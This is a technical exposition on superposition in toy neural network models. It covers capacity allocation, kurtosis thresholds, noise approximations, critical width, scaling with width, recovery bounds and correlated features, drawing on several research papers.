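Suppose a feature is active with probability p and, when active, follows a distribution with mean zero. The feature's kurtosis is then the kurtosis of that distribution divided by p.

| Activity when the feature is on | Kurtosis k | k exceeds 3 at densities below |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3/p | 1 |
| Uniform, centred on zero | 9/(5p) | 0.6 |
| One fixed size, either sign | 1/p | 1/3 |

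For a Gaussian feature that is active one time in ten, k is 30, so the feature-benefit term has a weight of 29 and the interference term has a weight of 2.

The reason is the same difference between p and p² that favours antipodal pairs in the ReLU model. Omitting a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, while a hallucinated product needs two active features. Fixing the variance at 1 makes this difference slightly less obvious, because active values get larger as they become rarer. Their fourth powers grow as 1/p², so the loss from omitting a feature grows as 1/p while the interference stays constant.

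At k = 3 both terms have weight 2, and the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix with entries v_i. If all v_i are 1, this is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the linear autoencoder with equal importances. In that case, letting features overlap never gives a lower loss than keeping m features and dropping the rest.

With two features and one neuron, storing one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of k − 1. The full-length pair (1, −1) has a loss of 4, which is lower than k − 1 only when k is above 5. Shortening both vectors to a squared length of (k − 1)/(k + 1) lowers the pair's loss to 4(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is below k − 1 for any k above 3.

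### Interference as a sum over single features

Interference concerns pairs of features, so improving the representation of one feature would seem to require knowing where all the others are. Capacity removes this difficulty. Write n_i for the squared length ‖W_i‖² (the number of features is still n, without a subscript). The definition of capacity says that C_i is n_i² divided by the sum of all squared overlaps with feature i, its own included. That sum is therefore n_i²/C_i, and removing the feature's overlap with itself leaves

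Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)² = n_i²/C_i − n_i²

so the whole loss is

L = Σ_i [ (k − 1)(n_i − v_i)² + 2n_i²(1/C_i − 1) ]

Each bracket contains the length and capacity of one feature. The others matter only because the capacities have to fit within the same budget. With the lengths held fixed, a little more capacity for feature i reduces the loss at the rate

2n_i²/C_i²

Scherlis and colleagues call this the marginal benefit of capacity. It depends on nothing but the feature itself.

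The length can adjust too. For a given capacity, the bracket is smallest at

n_i = (k − 1)v_i / (k − 3 + 2/C_i)

which is v_i for a feature with a whole dimension and shrinks towards zero as the capacity does. A feature with little room is best stored with a short vector. Putting this length back into the bracket gives the fraction of the omission loss that a capacity of C removes:

(k − 1)C / (2 + (k − 3)C)

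| Capacity | k = 1.8 | k = 3 | k = 9 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 12% | 25% | 57% | 83% |
| 1/2 | 29% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 3/4 | 55% | 75% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At k = 30, half a dimension lowers the loss nearly as much as a whole one. The first small increment of capacity lowers the loss about 210 times as fast as the last, a ratio of ((k − 1)/2)². At k = 3 the returns to capacity are constant, and below 3 they increase, so half a dimension gives less than half the benefit of a whole one.

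The linear autoencoder's loss can be rewritten in the same way when all features have equal variance V. The best squared length for feature i is n_i = C_i, and the loss becomes V Σ_i I_i(1 − C_i). Giving feature i more capacity lowers the loss at a constant rate of V I_i, whatever the sparsity. The best use of m units is therefore to give one to each of the m most important features, which is the solution the first experiment found.

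### Where the capacity goes

When two features each have part of a dimension, moving a little capacity to the one with the higher marginal benefit lowers the loss. At the optimum no such move can help, so all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit. A feature's marginal benefit can be below this shared value only if the feature has no capacity, and above it only if the feature has a full dimension.

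The marginal benefit is 2(n_i/C_i)², so the ratio n_i/C_i must be equal for all the sharing features. Call this ratio λ. Together with the formula for the best length, it gives

C_i = (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m. (Scherlis and colleagues call λ a Lagrange multiplier, the usual name for the price of a limited resource, although in this formula the price of a unit of capacity is 2λ².)

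For k above 3, the formula sorts features by their coefficients:

- A feature is ignored if v_i is below 2λ/(k − 1), because even its first sliver of capacity would bring less than the going rate.
- It shares dimensions if v_i lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ.
- It has a dimension to itself if v_i is above λ, because even the last sliver brings more than the going rate.

The range for sharing narrows as k falls toward 3 and disappears at 3, where both limits equal λ. Below 3, each feature has increasing returns to capacity. If two features share, moving capacity from one to the other makes each further unit worth less to the first and more to the second, so the loss keeps falling until the first has none or the second has a whole dimension. The m features with the largest coefficients therefore take all the capacity. At k = 3, features with equal coefficients are tied, and any division of capacity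 among them gives the same loss as long as all of it is used.

The argument requires every allocation to be possible, even though the capacities all come from a single matrix W. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m belongs to some W with orthogonal rows of equal length. The key step in the proof rotates two columns of a larger orthogonal matrix into each other, which moves squared length from one feature vector to the other without changing their total. In such a W, n_i is proportional to C_i, as the best lengths require. Features that have a whole dimension are orthogonal to all the others, so their lengths can be set separately.

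### Six features and three neurons

Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network in which every feature has coefficient 1 except the last, which has coefficient V. With six features and three neurons, equal coefficients give every feature a capacity of 1/2. At k = 9, that solution has a loss of 9.6, compared with 24 for keeping three features and dropping the other three.

As V grows, the odd feature takes capacity from the other five. It has a whole dimension once

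V ≥ 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4)

and it is ignored once V falls to 10/(3k + 1) or below.

| Kurtosis k | Density, if Gaussian | Ignored below V | Own dimension above V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 2.48 |
| no limit | towards 0 | towards 0 | 2.5 |

As sparsity increases, the lower limit keeps falling, so less and less important features get some capacity. At k = 30, a feature with V = 0.12 still gets a little, although omitting it would add only about 1.4% as much loss as omitting one of the others. The upper limit, however, stops rising at 2.5, so a feature whose coefficient is 2.5 times that of the others has a dimension to itself no matter how sparse the features are.

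The upper limit levels off because, at high k, every sharing feature is close to its full length and interference makes up nearly all of the remaining loss. The interference term has a weight of 2 for every feature, so k no longer affects how the sharing features divide capacity. With n_i close to v_i, equal marginal benefits make capacity proportional to v_i. If the odd feature has a whole dimension, the other five split the remaining two dimensions and hold 2/5 each, so the odd feature's capacity of 1 is 2.5 times theirs.

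### Trained networks and other activation functions

To check the calculation, Scherlis and colleagues compare two maps of the odd feature's capacity in the six-feature network at different sparsities and values of V. One map comes from the formula and the other from trained networks. They judge by eye that the trained map has the predicted form. On dense data with k below 3, the capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as V passes 1, while on sparser data it rises gradually through the range of sharing.

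A similar pattern occurs in physical matter, where a line of abrupt changes ends at a critical point and the change beyond it is gradual. Here the critical point is at k = 3 and V = 1. The capacity has kinks where sharing begins and ends, and Scherlis and colleagues consider it unclear whether the model has any counterpart to the universal scaling laws that physicists find near critical points.

They then replaced the square with a ReLU, and with a GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. Each time they changed the activation function in both the target and the network, so the network still had to simulate many neurons with few. The trained maps kept their general form, with an abrupt switch at mild sparsity and a region of gradual sharing at high sparsity. They also looked alike for six features in three neurons and six in five. These results suggest that diminishing returns under sparsity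 are not specific to the square. However, the exact loss holds only for the square, so there is no formula for where the boundaries should be with the other two functions.

### Blocks of features

If a network uses all of its capacity, the feature vectors have to fall into separate groups. A short proof in *Spectral Superposition* shows why. Let F be the matrix WWᵀ, which adds up the contributions of all features in the hidden space, and let F⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which reverses F wherever that is possible. The sum of squared overlaps in the definition of capacity is W_iᵀFW_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

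‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀFW_i)(W_iᵀF⁺W_i)

so C_i is at most W_iᵀF⁺W_i. Added up over all features, these upper limits equal the rank of W, which is at most m. The capacities can add up to m only if every feature reaches its own limit, and that happens only when F stretches W_i without turning it. In other words, each feature vector is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so features with different eigenvalues cannot interfere.

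Within a group with eigenvalue λ, capacity is proportional to squared length (n_i = λC_i), and the capacities add up to the number of dimensions the group occupies. Lengthening one vector in the group gives its feature more capacity and turns the vector further away from its neighbours. Once the feature's capacity reaches 1, its vector is at right angles to all of them and forms a group of its own.

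Scherlis and colleagues had already proved that these groups, which they call blocks, are the only way to use all the capacity. They report that their quadratic networks always put the sharing features into one large block, unlike the pairs, triangles and other small groups that Elhage and colleagues found in ReLU autoencoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the quadratic loss being lower for a large block, which is true in most cases but not all. The loss depends only on lengths and capacities, so when all six features have a coefficient of 1, three antipodal pairs have exactly the same loss as any other arrangement that gives each feature a capacity of 1/2. Nothing in the loss then pushes training towards the special angles that pairs require.

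Unequal coefficients usually require a large block. At k = 9 and V = 1.4, the best capacities are 0.76 for the odd feature and 0.45 for each of the others. No group of fewer than six adds up to a whole number of dimensions, so all six must share the three dimensions as one block.

Small blocks make the network easier to interpret, because a suitable rotation of the hidden space leaves each neuron with only a few features, whereas with one large block the neurons mix many features under any rotation.

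### Differences from the ReLU autoencoder

One part of this account does describe the autoencoder. *Spectral Superposition* trained ReLU autoencoders on 1,024 equally important features in 3,200 runs, using 16 to 512 hidden dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The capacities summed to approximately the number of hidden dimensions throughout, falling slightly short at high sparsity. The autoencoders therefore nearly meet the condition for blocks, and within each block most features have a capacity proportional to their squared length. At high sparsity, a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

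The autoencoder divides its capacity differently from the quadratic model. When Scherlis and colleagues mapped both models in the same way, they found a large region for the autoencoder where the odd feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, the capacity of each feature in an antipodal pair. In the quadratic model, the capacity passes through 1/2 without levelling off.

The required lengths offer a likely explanation. In the quadratic model, a more important feature should have a longer vector, and within a block a longer vector has more capacity, so one block can serve features of different importance. In the autoencoder, the output should reproduce every feature at its original size, which requires a length close to 1 whatever the feature's importance. Vectors of equal length in one block have equal capacities, so both features in a pair get about 1/2 even if one is more important. Scherlis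 and colleagues similarly suggest that one large block would restrict the lengths too much, and that small blocks help because each can be scaled separately. This fits features of unequal importance but does not explain why identical features also form pairs, since they could have equal lengths in a large block too. For identical features, better explanations are the ReLU's treatment of negative overlaps and the way errors add up when several features are active.

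The autoencoder also lacks the upper limit on sharing. With six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that the odd feature still shared a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. With six features in five dimensions, it did not share. The earlier loss calculations explain both results. Six features fit in three dimensions as three antipodal pairs. Giving one feature its own dimension leaves two dimensions for the other five, but antipodal pairs can fit only four features there, so the loss becomes proportional to p instead of p². The importance a feature needs to get its own dimension is therefore roughly proportional to 1/p. In five dimensions only one pair is needed, and the two least important features can form it.

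Some of the quadratic model's formulas do not hold even approximately in the ReLU model. The quadratic model's interference term depends only on the features' lengths and capacities. In the ReLU model, arrangements with the same lengths and capacities can have different losses, as the cube and the square antiprism do, so a feature's marginal benefit does not depend only on its own capacity and length.

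The threshold at k = 3 also fails for the toy autoencoder. Its features are uniform on [0, 1] when active, and after centring, their kurtosis is above 3 only at densities below about 0.41. Yet the two-feature network showed that two equally important features can gain from sharing a dimension at any density below 1. The fourth moment appears in the quadratic loss because the network squares its inputs and the loss squares the result. An autoencoder's loss has no fourth power of this kind, and in the linear case only the variance matters.

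*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise limits the kurtosis rule to independent features and the quadratic loss. It adds that capacity on its own describes how feature vectors are arranged, not how accurately a decoder recovers the features. A capacity of 1/2 removes 94% of the loss from omitting a feature in the quadratic model at k = 30, but only half in the linear autoencoder at any sparsity.

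## Thousands of features: crosstalk treated as noise

The exact losses so far came from networks in which only a few features could interfere with any one output. Guo and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on an average input. Only about one input in 10²⁰ has exactly one active feature, the case L_1 describes. On a typical input, every output receives leaks from about 50 features, some positive and some negative, and the set of active features changes from input to input. A sum of many small, roughly independent contributions is approximately Gaussian, so its mean and variance are enough to estimate the loss without tracking each pair of features.

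### How large the noise is

Suppose a network represents r of its n features, all with vectors of the same length s, and omits the rest. If E of the represented features are active, the interference at output i is s²η_i, where

η_i = Σ_j cos θ_ij v_j

The sum runs over the active represented features other than i, v_j is the activity of feature j, and θ_ij is the angle between the two vectors. The bias can cancel the mean of η_i, so only its variance matters:

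σ² = E × (mean square of v) × (mean square of cos θ)

Guo and colleagues draw activity uniformly from [0, 2], which gives a mean of 1 and a mean square of 4/3.

The network can influence only the last factor, and the Welch bound on the mean squared overlap, quoted earlier for the linear model, limits how small it can be. The bound has a short proof. Scale the r vectors to length 1 and form the table of all their inner products. Its eigenvalues add up to r, and at most m of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least r²/m. That sum also equals the sum of the squares of all entries in the table. Subtracting the r diagonal entries, each equal to 1, and dividing by the r(r − 1) others gives

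mean square of cos θ ≥ (r − m)/(m(r − 1))

The bound is reached only when the m eigenvalues are equal, which means that the vectors spread evenly over all directions. When r is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, which is also the average for random directions. A network with far more features than dimensions can therefore do little to reduce the variance by choosing its directions well.

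The table gives the standard deviation σ for 50 active features when the network represents all 10,000 and reaches the bound. The average activity of an active feature is 1.

| Hidden dimensions m | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 265 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 |

At 100 dimensions, the noise is almost as large as the signal.

### Represented and omitted features

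The loss per feature is then a weighted average,

L = (1/n) [ r L_rep + (n − r) L_unrep ]

An omitted feature adds the usual loss, L_unrep = 4p/3 − p² for activity on [0, 2]. This is about 0.0066 at a density of p = 50/10,000 = 0.005.

A represented feature can go wrong in two ways. When it is inactive, noise may push its output above zero, and when it is active, its output may have the wrong size. Inactive features outnumber active ones by 199 to 1, so even a small leak at each inactive output would add up to a large loss. The network suppresses the leak with a negative bias of β standard deviations and makes the vectors slightly longer to compensate. When the noise is small, the approximation by Guo and colleagues reduces to

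L_rep ≈ σ² [ T(β) + p + pβ²/4 ]

T(β) is the leak at inactive outputs, the average squared amount by which a standard Gaussian variable exceeds β. The second term, p, is the noise that reaches active outputs. The third is the damage the bias does to active outputs after the vectors have lengthened. A bias subtracts the same amount from every activity, while a longer vector adds an amount proportional to the activity, so the two cannot cancel at every level. (If active features always had the same strength, they would cancel and the third term would vanish.)

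At p = 0.005, the best β is about 2.4. The bias then causes about 51% of a represented feature's loss, noise at active outputs causes 36%, and leaks at inactive outputs cause only 13%. The pentagon's loss split similarly.

As features become rarer, the best β approaches √(2 ln(1/p)), and the third term dominates:

L_rep ≈ (σ²p/2) ln(1/p) ≈ (2/3) p² (r/m) ln(1/p)

The second form assumes that r is much larger than m. At p = 0.005, the first form is only about 4% below the value with the best β, although it assumes a β of 3.3. The factor p² also appears for antipodal pairs, where interference also needs two active features. The logarithm is new, and it enters because one bias has to keep an output near zero on about 1/p inputs for every input on which the feature is active.

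### How many features to represent

Each represented feature receives noise from the others and adds noise to them. L_rep is proportional to r, so the total loss of the represented features, r L_rep, is proportional to r². The loss from omission falls only in proportion to r. Minimising the sum gives

r = mn / (Ē ln(n/Ē))

where Ē = np is the average number of active features. Once this value reaches n, the network should represent everything. That happens at the critical width

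m* = Ē ln(n/Ē)

(Width is another word for the number of hidden dimensions.) With 10,000 features and 50 active, m* is about 265.

At this width, a represented feature has only half the loss of an omitted one. Representing a new feature also adds noise to all the others. If we ignored that noise and compared only the losses of a single feature, we would conclude that everything should be represented already at half the critical width.

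The figure of 265 is a rough estimate. In the main text, Guo and colleagues claim only that m* grows in proportion to Ē ln(n/Ē), with a constant of order 1. They derive the constant in the appendix as 4σ_v²/(v̄² + σ_v²), where v̄ and σ_v² are the mean and variance of an active feature's activity. This equals 1 for activity on [0, 2]. Under this formula, a wider spread of activity raises the critical width, but in trained networks it lowers it. Minimising the approximate loss numerically, without the simplifications for rare features, gives the correct direction for this effect.

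### What training does

Guo and colleagues trained each network for 30,000 steps on fresh inputs, starting with feature vectors of length 1 in random directions. Although all features had the same density and importance, the vector lengths in narrow networks split into two groups, one near zero and one of order 1, and the biases split in the same way. Since the features do not differ in the data, the random starting weights and training samples must determine which ones a network drops. In wide networks, all the vectors have nearly the same length. For 50 active features, Guo and colleagues count networks with 350 or more dimensions as representing every feature, which is somewhat above the estimate of 265.

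The paper counts represented features with (Σ‖W_i‖²)²/Σ‖W_i‖⁴, which equals k if k vectors have the same length and the others are zero. The count exceeds m at every width tested, so even the networks that drop features are in superposition. As the width grows, the fraction of represented features rises smoothly to 1 and stays there. This is a continuous phase transition, unlike the jump between dropping and sharing in the two-feature network. The differences between ten runs with different random seeds are too small to see on the plots.

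The loss behaves differently on the two sides of the transition:

- Well below the critical width, omitted features dominate and L ≈ 4Ē/(3n). Doubling the number of active features doubles the loss, and extra width helps only slowly.
- Well above it, noise dominates and L ≈ (2/3)(Ē²/(mn)) ln(n/Ē). Doubling the width halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 multiplies it by about 3.5.

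With 50 active features and 1,000 dimensions, the approximate loss is about 12% of the loss from omitting every feature. With 4,000 dimensions, it is about 2%.

Once the trained networks represent all the features, they have a slightly lower loss than predicted. To explain this, Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all vectors must have the same length, and which closely matches the ordinary network in this phase. Its mean squared overlap reached the Welch bound, so it could not reduce the variance of the noise further, but it could still change the shape of the distribution. In wider networks the noise was skewed, with a thinner positive tail than a Gaussian has. Only the positive tail passes the bias and the ReLU, so this skew lowers the loss. The preference for negative overlaps that produced antipodal pairs therefore still appears, as a slight asymmetry among thousands of small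 overlaps. Replacing the Gaussian with the measured distribution made the predicted loss match the trained one. The skew depends roughly on m/n and disappears when n is much larger than m.

As in the polygon networks, the outputs of omitted features typically get stuck at zero instead of reaching the best constant. At a density of 0.005, this adds only about 0.4% to the loss of an omitted feature.

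Another experiment varied how much the number of active features changed from one input to the next, while keeping the average fixed. More variation raised both the critical width and the loss of networks that represented every feature. These networks use the same bias for all inputs, so it is too weak when many features are active and needlessly strong when few are. Inputs with many active features also have more active outputs and more noise at each one. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because if all features always fired together, one vector could record whether they were on or off.

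### Unequal frequencies

Guo and colleagues next made some features more frequent than others by setting p_i proportional to i^(−ε), so ε = 0 gives equal frequencies. With ε = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most frequent feature has about five times the average frequency, and the rarest has about 0.8 times the average.

As width increases, networks tend to represent frequent features first and the rarest last. The critical width rises with ε because omitting the rarest features adds less and less loss, while representing them still adds noise. For ε up to about 1, represented and omitted features remain clearly separated. At ε = 2, lengths vary continuously across features, with no boundary between the two groups.

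Among represented features, the more frequent ones have more capacity. The paper measures this by scaling all vectors to length 1 and computing the leverage score, the upper limit on capacity described in the last section. The scores add up to m, and the variance of the noise at an output is inversely proportional to its feature's score. Frequent features therefore receive less noise. They also need less filtering, so their biases are less negative and their vectors are shorter.

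Total loss falls as frequencies become more unequal, even when the average number of active features stays the same. The approximation described above does not capture this because it is isotropic, meaning that it spreads the represented features evenly over all directions and gives every output the same noise. In the limit of rare features and large widths, its loss depends only on the average density, which does not change with ε.

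Suppose the feature frequencies p_i start out equal and become slightly unequal while the network's weights stay fixed. In this approximation, the loss is linear in each p_i for fixed weights and total noise, so the increases and decreases cancel and the loss doesn't change. If the weights can change, the network can move capacity from rare features to frequent ones, whose active outputs affect the loss on more inputs. It does so only if this lowers the loss, and the reduction is proportional to the sum of the squared deviations of the p_i from their average.

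Ignoring logarithms, the loss of feature i is roughly proportional to p_i/h_i, where h_i is its leverage score. If the total score is fixed, the total loss is smallest when h_i is proportional to √p_i, so a feature four times as frequent as another should have twice the score. This allocation lowers the total loss by about 1% at ε = 0.2 and 11% at ε = 0.5, compared with equal scores.

Guo and colleagues work out the adjustments in more detail by expanding the loss around equal frequencies. The expansion correctly predicts whether lengths, biases and leverage scores rise or fall, but it overestimates by how much. It assumes that every density is close to the average, which is far from true when one feature is five times as frequent. It also assumes that each feature overlaps with frequent and rare features alike, whereas trained networks can arrange their vectors by frequency.

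### Loss that falls as one over the width

The result for wide networks extends *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which used almost the same autoencoder but modified weight decay to control how many features it represented. Ordinary weight decay leaves many features out, as it did in the two-feature network, while negative weight decay pulls every vector's length towards 1, so the network represents all or nearly all features.

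When the network omits many features, its loss is close to 4/3 times the sum of the omitted features' densities, so the effect of width depends on how those densities are distributed. If the density p_i of the i-th most frequent feature is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, and the network keeps the m most frequent features, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

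When the network represents everything, the squared overlaps set the loss, and these shrink as 1/m. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to a power of the width for 10,240 features with three different patterns of frequency:

| Frequencies fall with rank | Fitted exponent of 1/m |
|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| As a power law, α = 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

For very unequal frequencies the loss falls faster, with an exponent of about 2(α − 1) once α exceeds 1.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a limit of about m²/2 on the number of vectors in m dimensions that can all have equally small overlaps. Rarer features beyond that number overlap more strongly, and their total density falls as m^(−2(α−1)). The argument is heuristic, and the paper presents the rule for combining the two exponents as an observation.

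In these experiments, the modified weight decay forced the networks to represent every feature. Guo and colleagues trained without weight decay and found that networks represent every feature anyway if they are wide enough. Loss should therefore vary inversely with width only above this critical width, which the earlier experiments could not show.

The two papers also seem to disagree on two other points. Liu and colleagues found the loss roughly proportional to the number of active features, whereas the later paper finds it nearly proportional to the square of that number in networks that represent every feature. The earlier experiments had only about 1 to 7.5 active features on average. With so few, much of the interference comes from one sender at a time, and positive interference from a single sender is proportional to p. The earlier paper also finds that frequent features tend to have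 vectors longer than 1 and rare features vectors shorter than 1, while the later paper finds that length decreases with frequency. The pull towards length 1 in the earlier experiments, or their more unequal frequencies, may explain the difference in length, but neither paper establishes this.

The loss of wide networks agrees, apart from the logarithm, with the earlier result of *The Persian Rug*, by Cowsik and colleagues. According to Guo and colleagues, that analysis assumes a solution in which all features are interchangeable. This assumption rules out partial representation, in which a network keeps some identical features and drops others. Ivanitskiy and colleagues add that the model in *The Persian Rug* has separate encoder and decoder matrices. The product of these matrices still has equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries that average to zero, and the biases are all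 close to the same small negative number. Tied weights therefore do not seem essential to this kind of solution.

Liu and colleagues also compared their result with four families of language models, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature. After subtracting a constant for the unpredictability of text, they found the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. This is suggestively close to an exponent of −1, but wider language models usually also have more layers, so the paper assumes that losses from processing in those layers fall at a similar rate.

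### Recovering which features are active

In compressed sensing, recovering a signal with Ē non-zero entries out of n also takes on the order of Ē ln(n/Ē) random measurements. Guo and colleagues connect this with the recovery theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, and suggest that networks start leaving out features at about the width below which a single bias and ReLU cannot separate active features from inactive ones.

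For binary features and evenly spread vectors of length 1, a suitable bias identifies exactly which features are active with probability at least 1 − δ when their expected number is at most

m [ 1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − c/6 ]

where c is the largest overlap in absolute value. The proof puts the threshold at half of a feature's own signal, bounds the probability that noise at one output exceeds that half, and adds up the probabilities for all n outputs. That last step produces the logarithm.

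The guarantee has the same form as the critical width but is much more conservative. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and a 99% chance of success, it allows only about 3.6 active features on average, even if c is as small as the Welch–Rankin bound permits. The networks with 50 active features needed only a few hundred dimensions to represent every feature. They could tolerate errors at some outputs because, under the squared loss, representing a feature only has to be better than omitting it.

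Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the exact limit for the stricter guarantee, which covers every possible pattern of active features, when the vectors are equiangular (all overlaps equal the Welch–Rankin bound in size) and n is above m + 1. The limit is 1/c rounded up to a whole number, then halved and rounded down. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, such vectors, if they exist, would allow any 17 features to be active. This is more than the guarantee for random patterns allows, because at this size the constants in that guarantee outweigh its faster growth with m. The theorems therefore support how the critical width depends on m and n but don't explain its numerical value.

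### What can be proved about the loss

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove bounds on the squared loss itself, without treating the interference as Gaussian. Their autoencoder has no biases and equally important features, and it replaces the ReLU with a power, t^q, where q is an odd whole number. The bounds are on how much the best possible weights reduce the loss, compared with a network that stores nothing. They omit constants that depend on q and the distribution of activity, and they assume more than m^q features.

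Without superposition, the network reduces the loss by an amount of order pm, as a linear network does. With superposition and q of 3 or more, it can reduce the loss by up to order pm^q. For cubes (q = 3) and ten dimensions (m = 10), this reduction is up to a hundred times as large, again ignoring constants.

A power activation suppresses small numbers. An overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 when cubed, while a feature's own coefficient of 1 remains 1. The activation therefore reduces interference, partly replacing the negative bias in the ReLU model. It also distorts the signal, because an activity of 0.5 becomes 0.125. For Gaussian activity, a cubic output removes at most 60% of a feature's loss, even without interference.

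The upper bound uses the identity

(u·v)^q = u^⊗q · v^⊗q

where u^⊗q is the list of all products of q entries of u, with m^q entries in total. Each output of the network is therefore a linear function of a list of m^q numbers computed from the hidden layer. Linear outputs can remove a loss of order p for each number in the list, and no more.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner show that a network can reach this order by constructing m^q vectors with overlaps of at most a constant times 1/√m. They use finite fields because the largest overlap among random vectors would be greater by a factor of about √(log m). If p is at most m^(−q), the network stores all m^q vectors and reduces the loss by order pm^q, which matches the upper bound.

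For denser features, interference from several active features becomes too large, so the construction stores only about mp^(1/q − 1) features and removes a loss of order mp^(1/q). The ReLU networks similarly left out some identical features as density rose, but the proof does not show that this is the best strategy. The upper bound remains pm^q. A second upper bound of order m also applies for some distributions of activity, including Gaussian but not uniform.

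With ten dimensions, q = 3 and all constants set to 1, the bounds are:

| Density p | Removed without superposition | Lower bound with superposition | Upper bound with superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The bounds do not meet between p = m^(−q) and p = 1. Numerical optimisation with 6,000 features, 10 or 15 dimensions and q = 3 shows the expected proportionality to p in the very sparse regime, but the correct curve at higher densities remains unclear.

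This gap includes the conditions that the noise approximation was designed for. In the very sparse regime, where the order of the best loss is known, at most one of the m^q stored features is active on average. That is close to the situation that L_1 describes, and far from 50 active features at once. The proof also doesn't establish what training will find. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think it unlikely that gradient descent will find anything as structured as their finite-field vectors. They expect their methods to extend to features of unequal importance, but have not proved bounds for them.

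## Correlated features and other objectives

The linear loss splits exactly into the two penalties only when features are uncorrelated and the loss sums squared errors over all outputs. Correlated features add terms that belong to neither penalty, and interference can then lower the loss. Under a different objective, the two penalties may keep their form with different weights, or they may no longer describe the loss.

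### Cross terms in the linear model

The exact split relied on products of different features averaging to zero. For correlated features they do not, and with A for WᵀW, as before, they add two terms to the average squared error at output i:

−2(1 − A_ii) Σ_{j≠i} A_ij Cov(x_i, x_j) + Σ_{j≠k} A_ij A_ik Cov(x_j, x_k)

where j and k in the second sum are different features other than i.

The first term is negative when feature i tends to be active with features whose vectors overlap positively with its own, and when output i returns less than the full value of feature i. The leak from those features then makes up part of the missing value. If output i already returns the full value, the term is zero. The second term concerns pairs of features that leak into output i. When two such features occur together, their leaks add up if they have the same sign and cancel if they have opposite signs.

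A small example has two features of importance 1 and one hidden dimension. Both features are active with probability p, and otherwise both are zero. When active, their values are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Their covariance is p(1 − p)/4, so at a density of p = 0.1 their correlation is about 0.73. The table gives the linear loss in units of the variance V.

| W | Feature-benefit term | Interference term | Cross term | Total |
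|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.73 | 0.27 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.73 | 1.73 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without the correlation, the first three arrangements would tie at a loss of 1. With it, the merged arrangement, (0.71, 0.71), has by far the lowest loss. It has the same weights as the second minimum that Gerraty found. Half of each output comes from the feature itself and half from interference. Removing the interference and keeping only the feature's own half would raise the loss from 0.27 to 0.5.

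When importances are equal, the lowest linear loss is the sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. A linear network keeps the directions of greatest variance, and when features are correlated, these directions usually mix several features. The proof that overlap never lowers the loss therefore fails in this case.

### Merging in the ReLU model

A ReLU doesn't affect the merged pair, because the average of two activities is never negative. It does improve the antipodal pair, so the comparison has to be made again. Let q be the probability that both features are active. At equal importance, the losses are:

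| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| One feature dropped, best bias | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Antipodal pair (1, −1), zero biases | q/3 |
| Merged pair (0.71, 0.71), zero biases | p/3 − q/4 |

Merging beats dropping when q is above p², that is, when the features are positively correlated. It beats the antipodal pair when q is above 4p/7, so the second feature must be active more than 57% of the time when the first is. In the earlier comparison of sharing with dropping, the limit for antipodal pairs was 92.5% at a density of 0.1, because merging was not included. For independent features, q = p² and the new limit becomes the familiar density of 4/7.

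The one-active-feature loss L_1 doesn't help with two fully linked features (ones that are always active together). No input has exactly one active feature, so L_1 has zero weight in the full loss.

### Which features go where

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU networks on linked features of this kind, which they call correlated sets. They also used anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time. With two hidden dimensions, the trained networks arranged the features as follows:

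| Data | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Two correlated pairs | Members of a pair at right angles |
| Two anticorrelated pairs | Members of a pair opposite each other |
| Three correlated pairs | A hexagon, with members of a pair side by side |

The losses above explain the first two rows. Four features in two dimensions can form two antipodal pairs. If each feature is opposite one from the other correlated set, the total loss is 2p²/3, because the sets are independent of each other. If each is opposite the other feature in its own set, the loss is 2p/3, which is twenty times as much at a density of 0.05. Merging the two features in each set gives a loss of p/6, so pairing features across sets has the lowest loss of the three when the density is below 1/4. Anticorrelated features are never active together, so they can be opposite each other at no loss.

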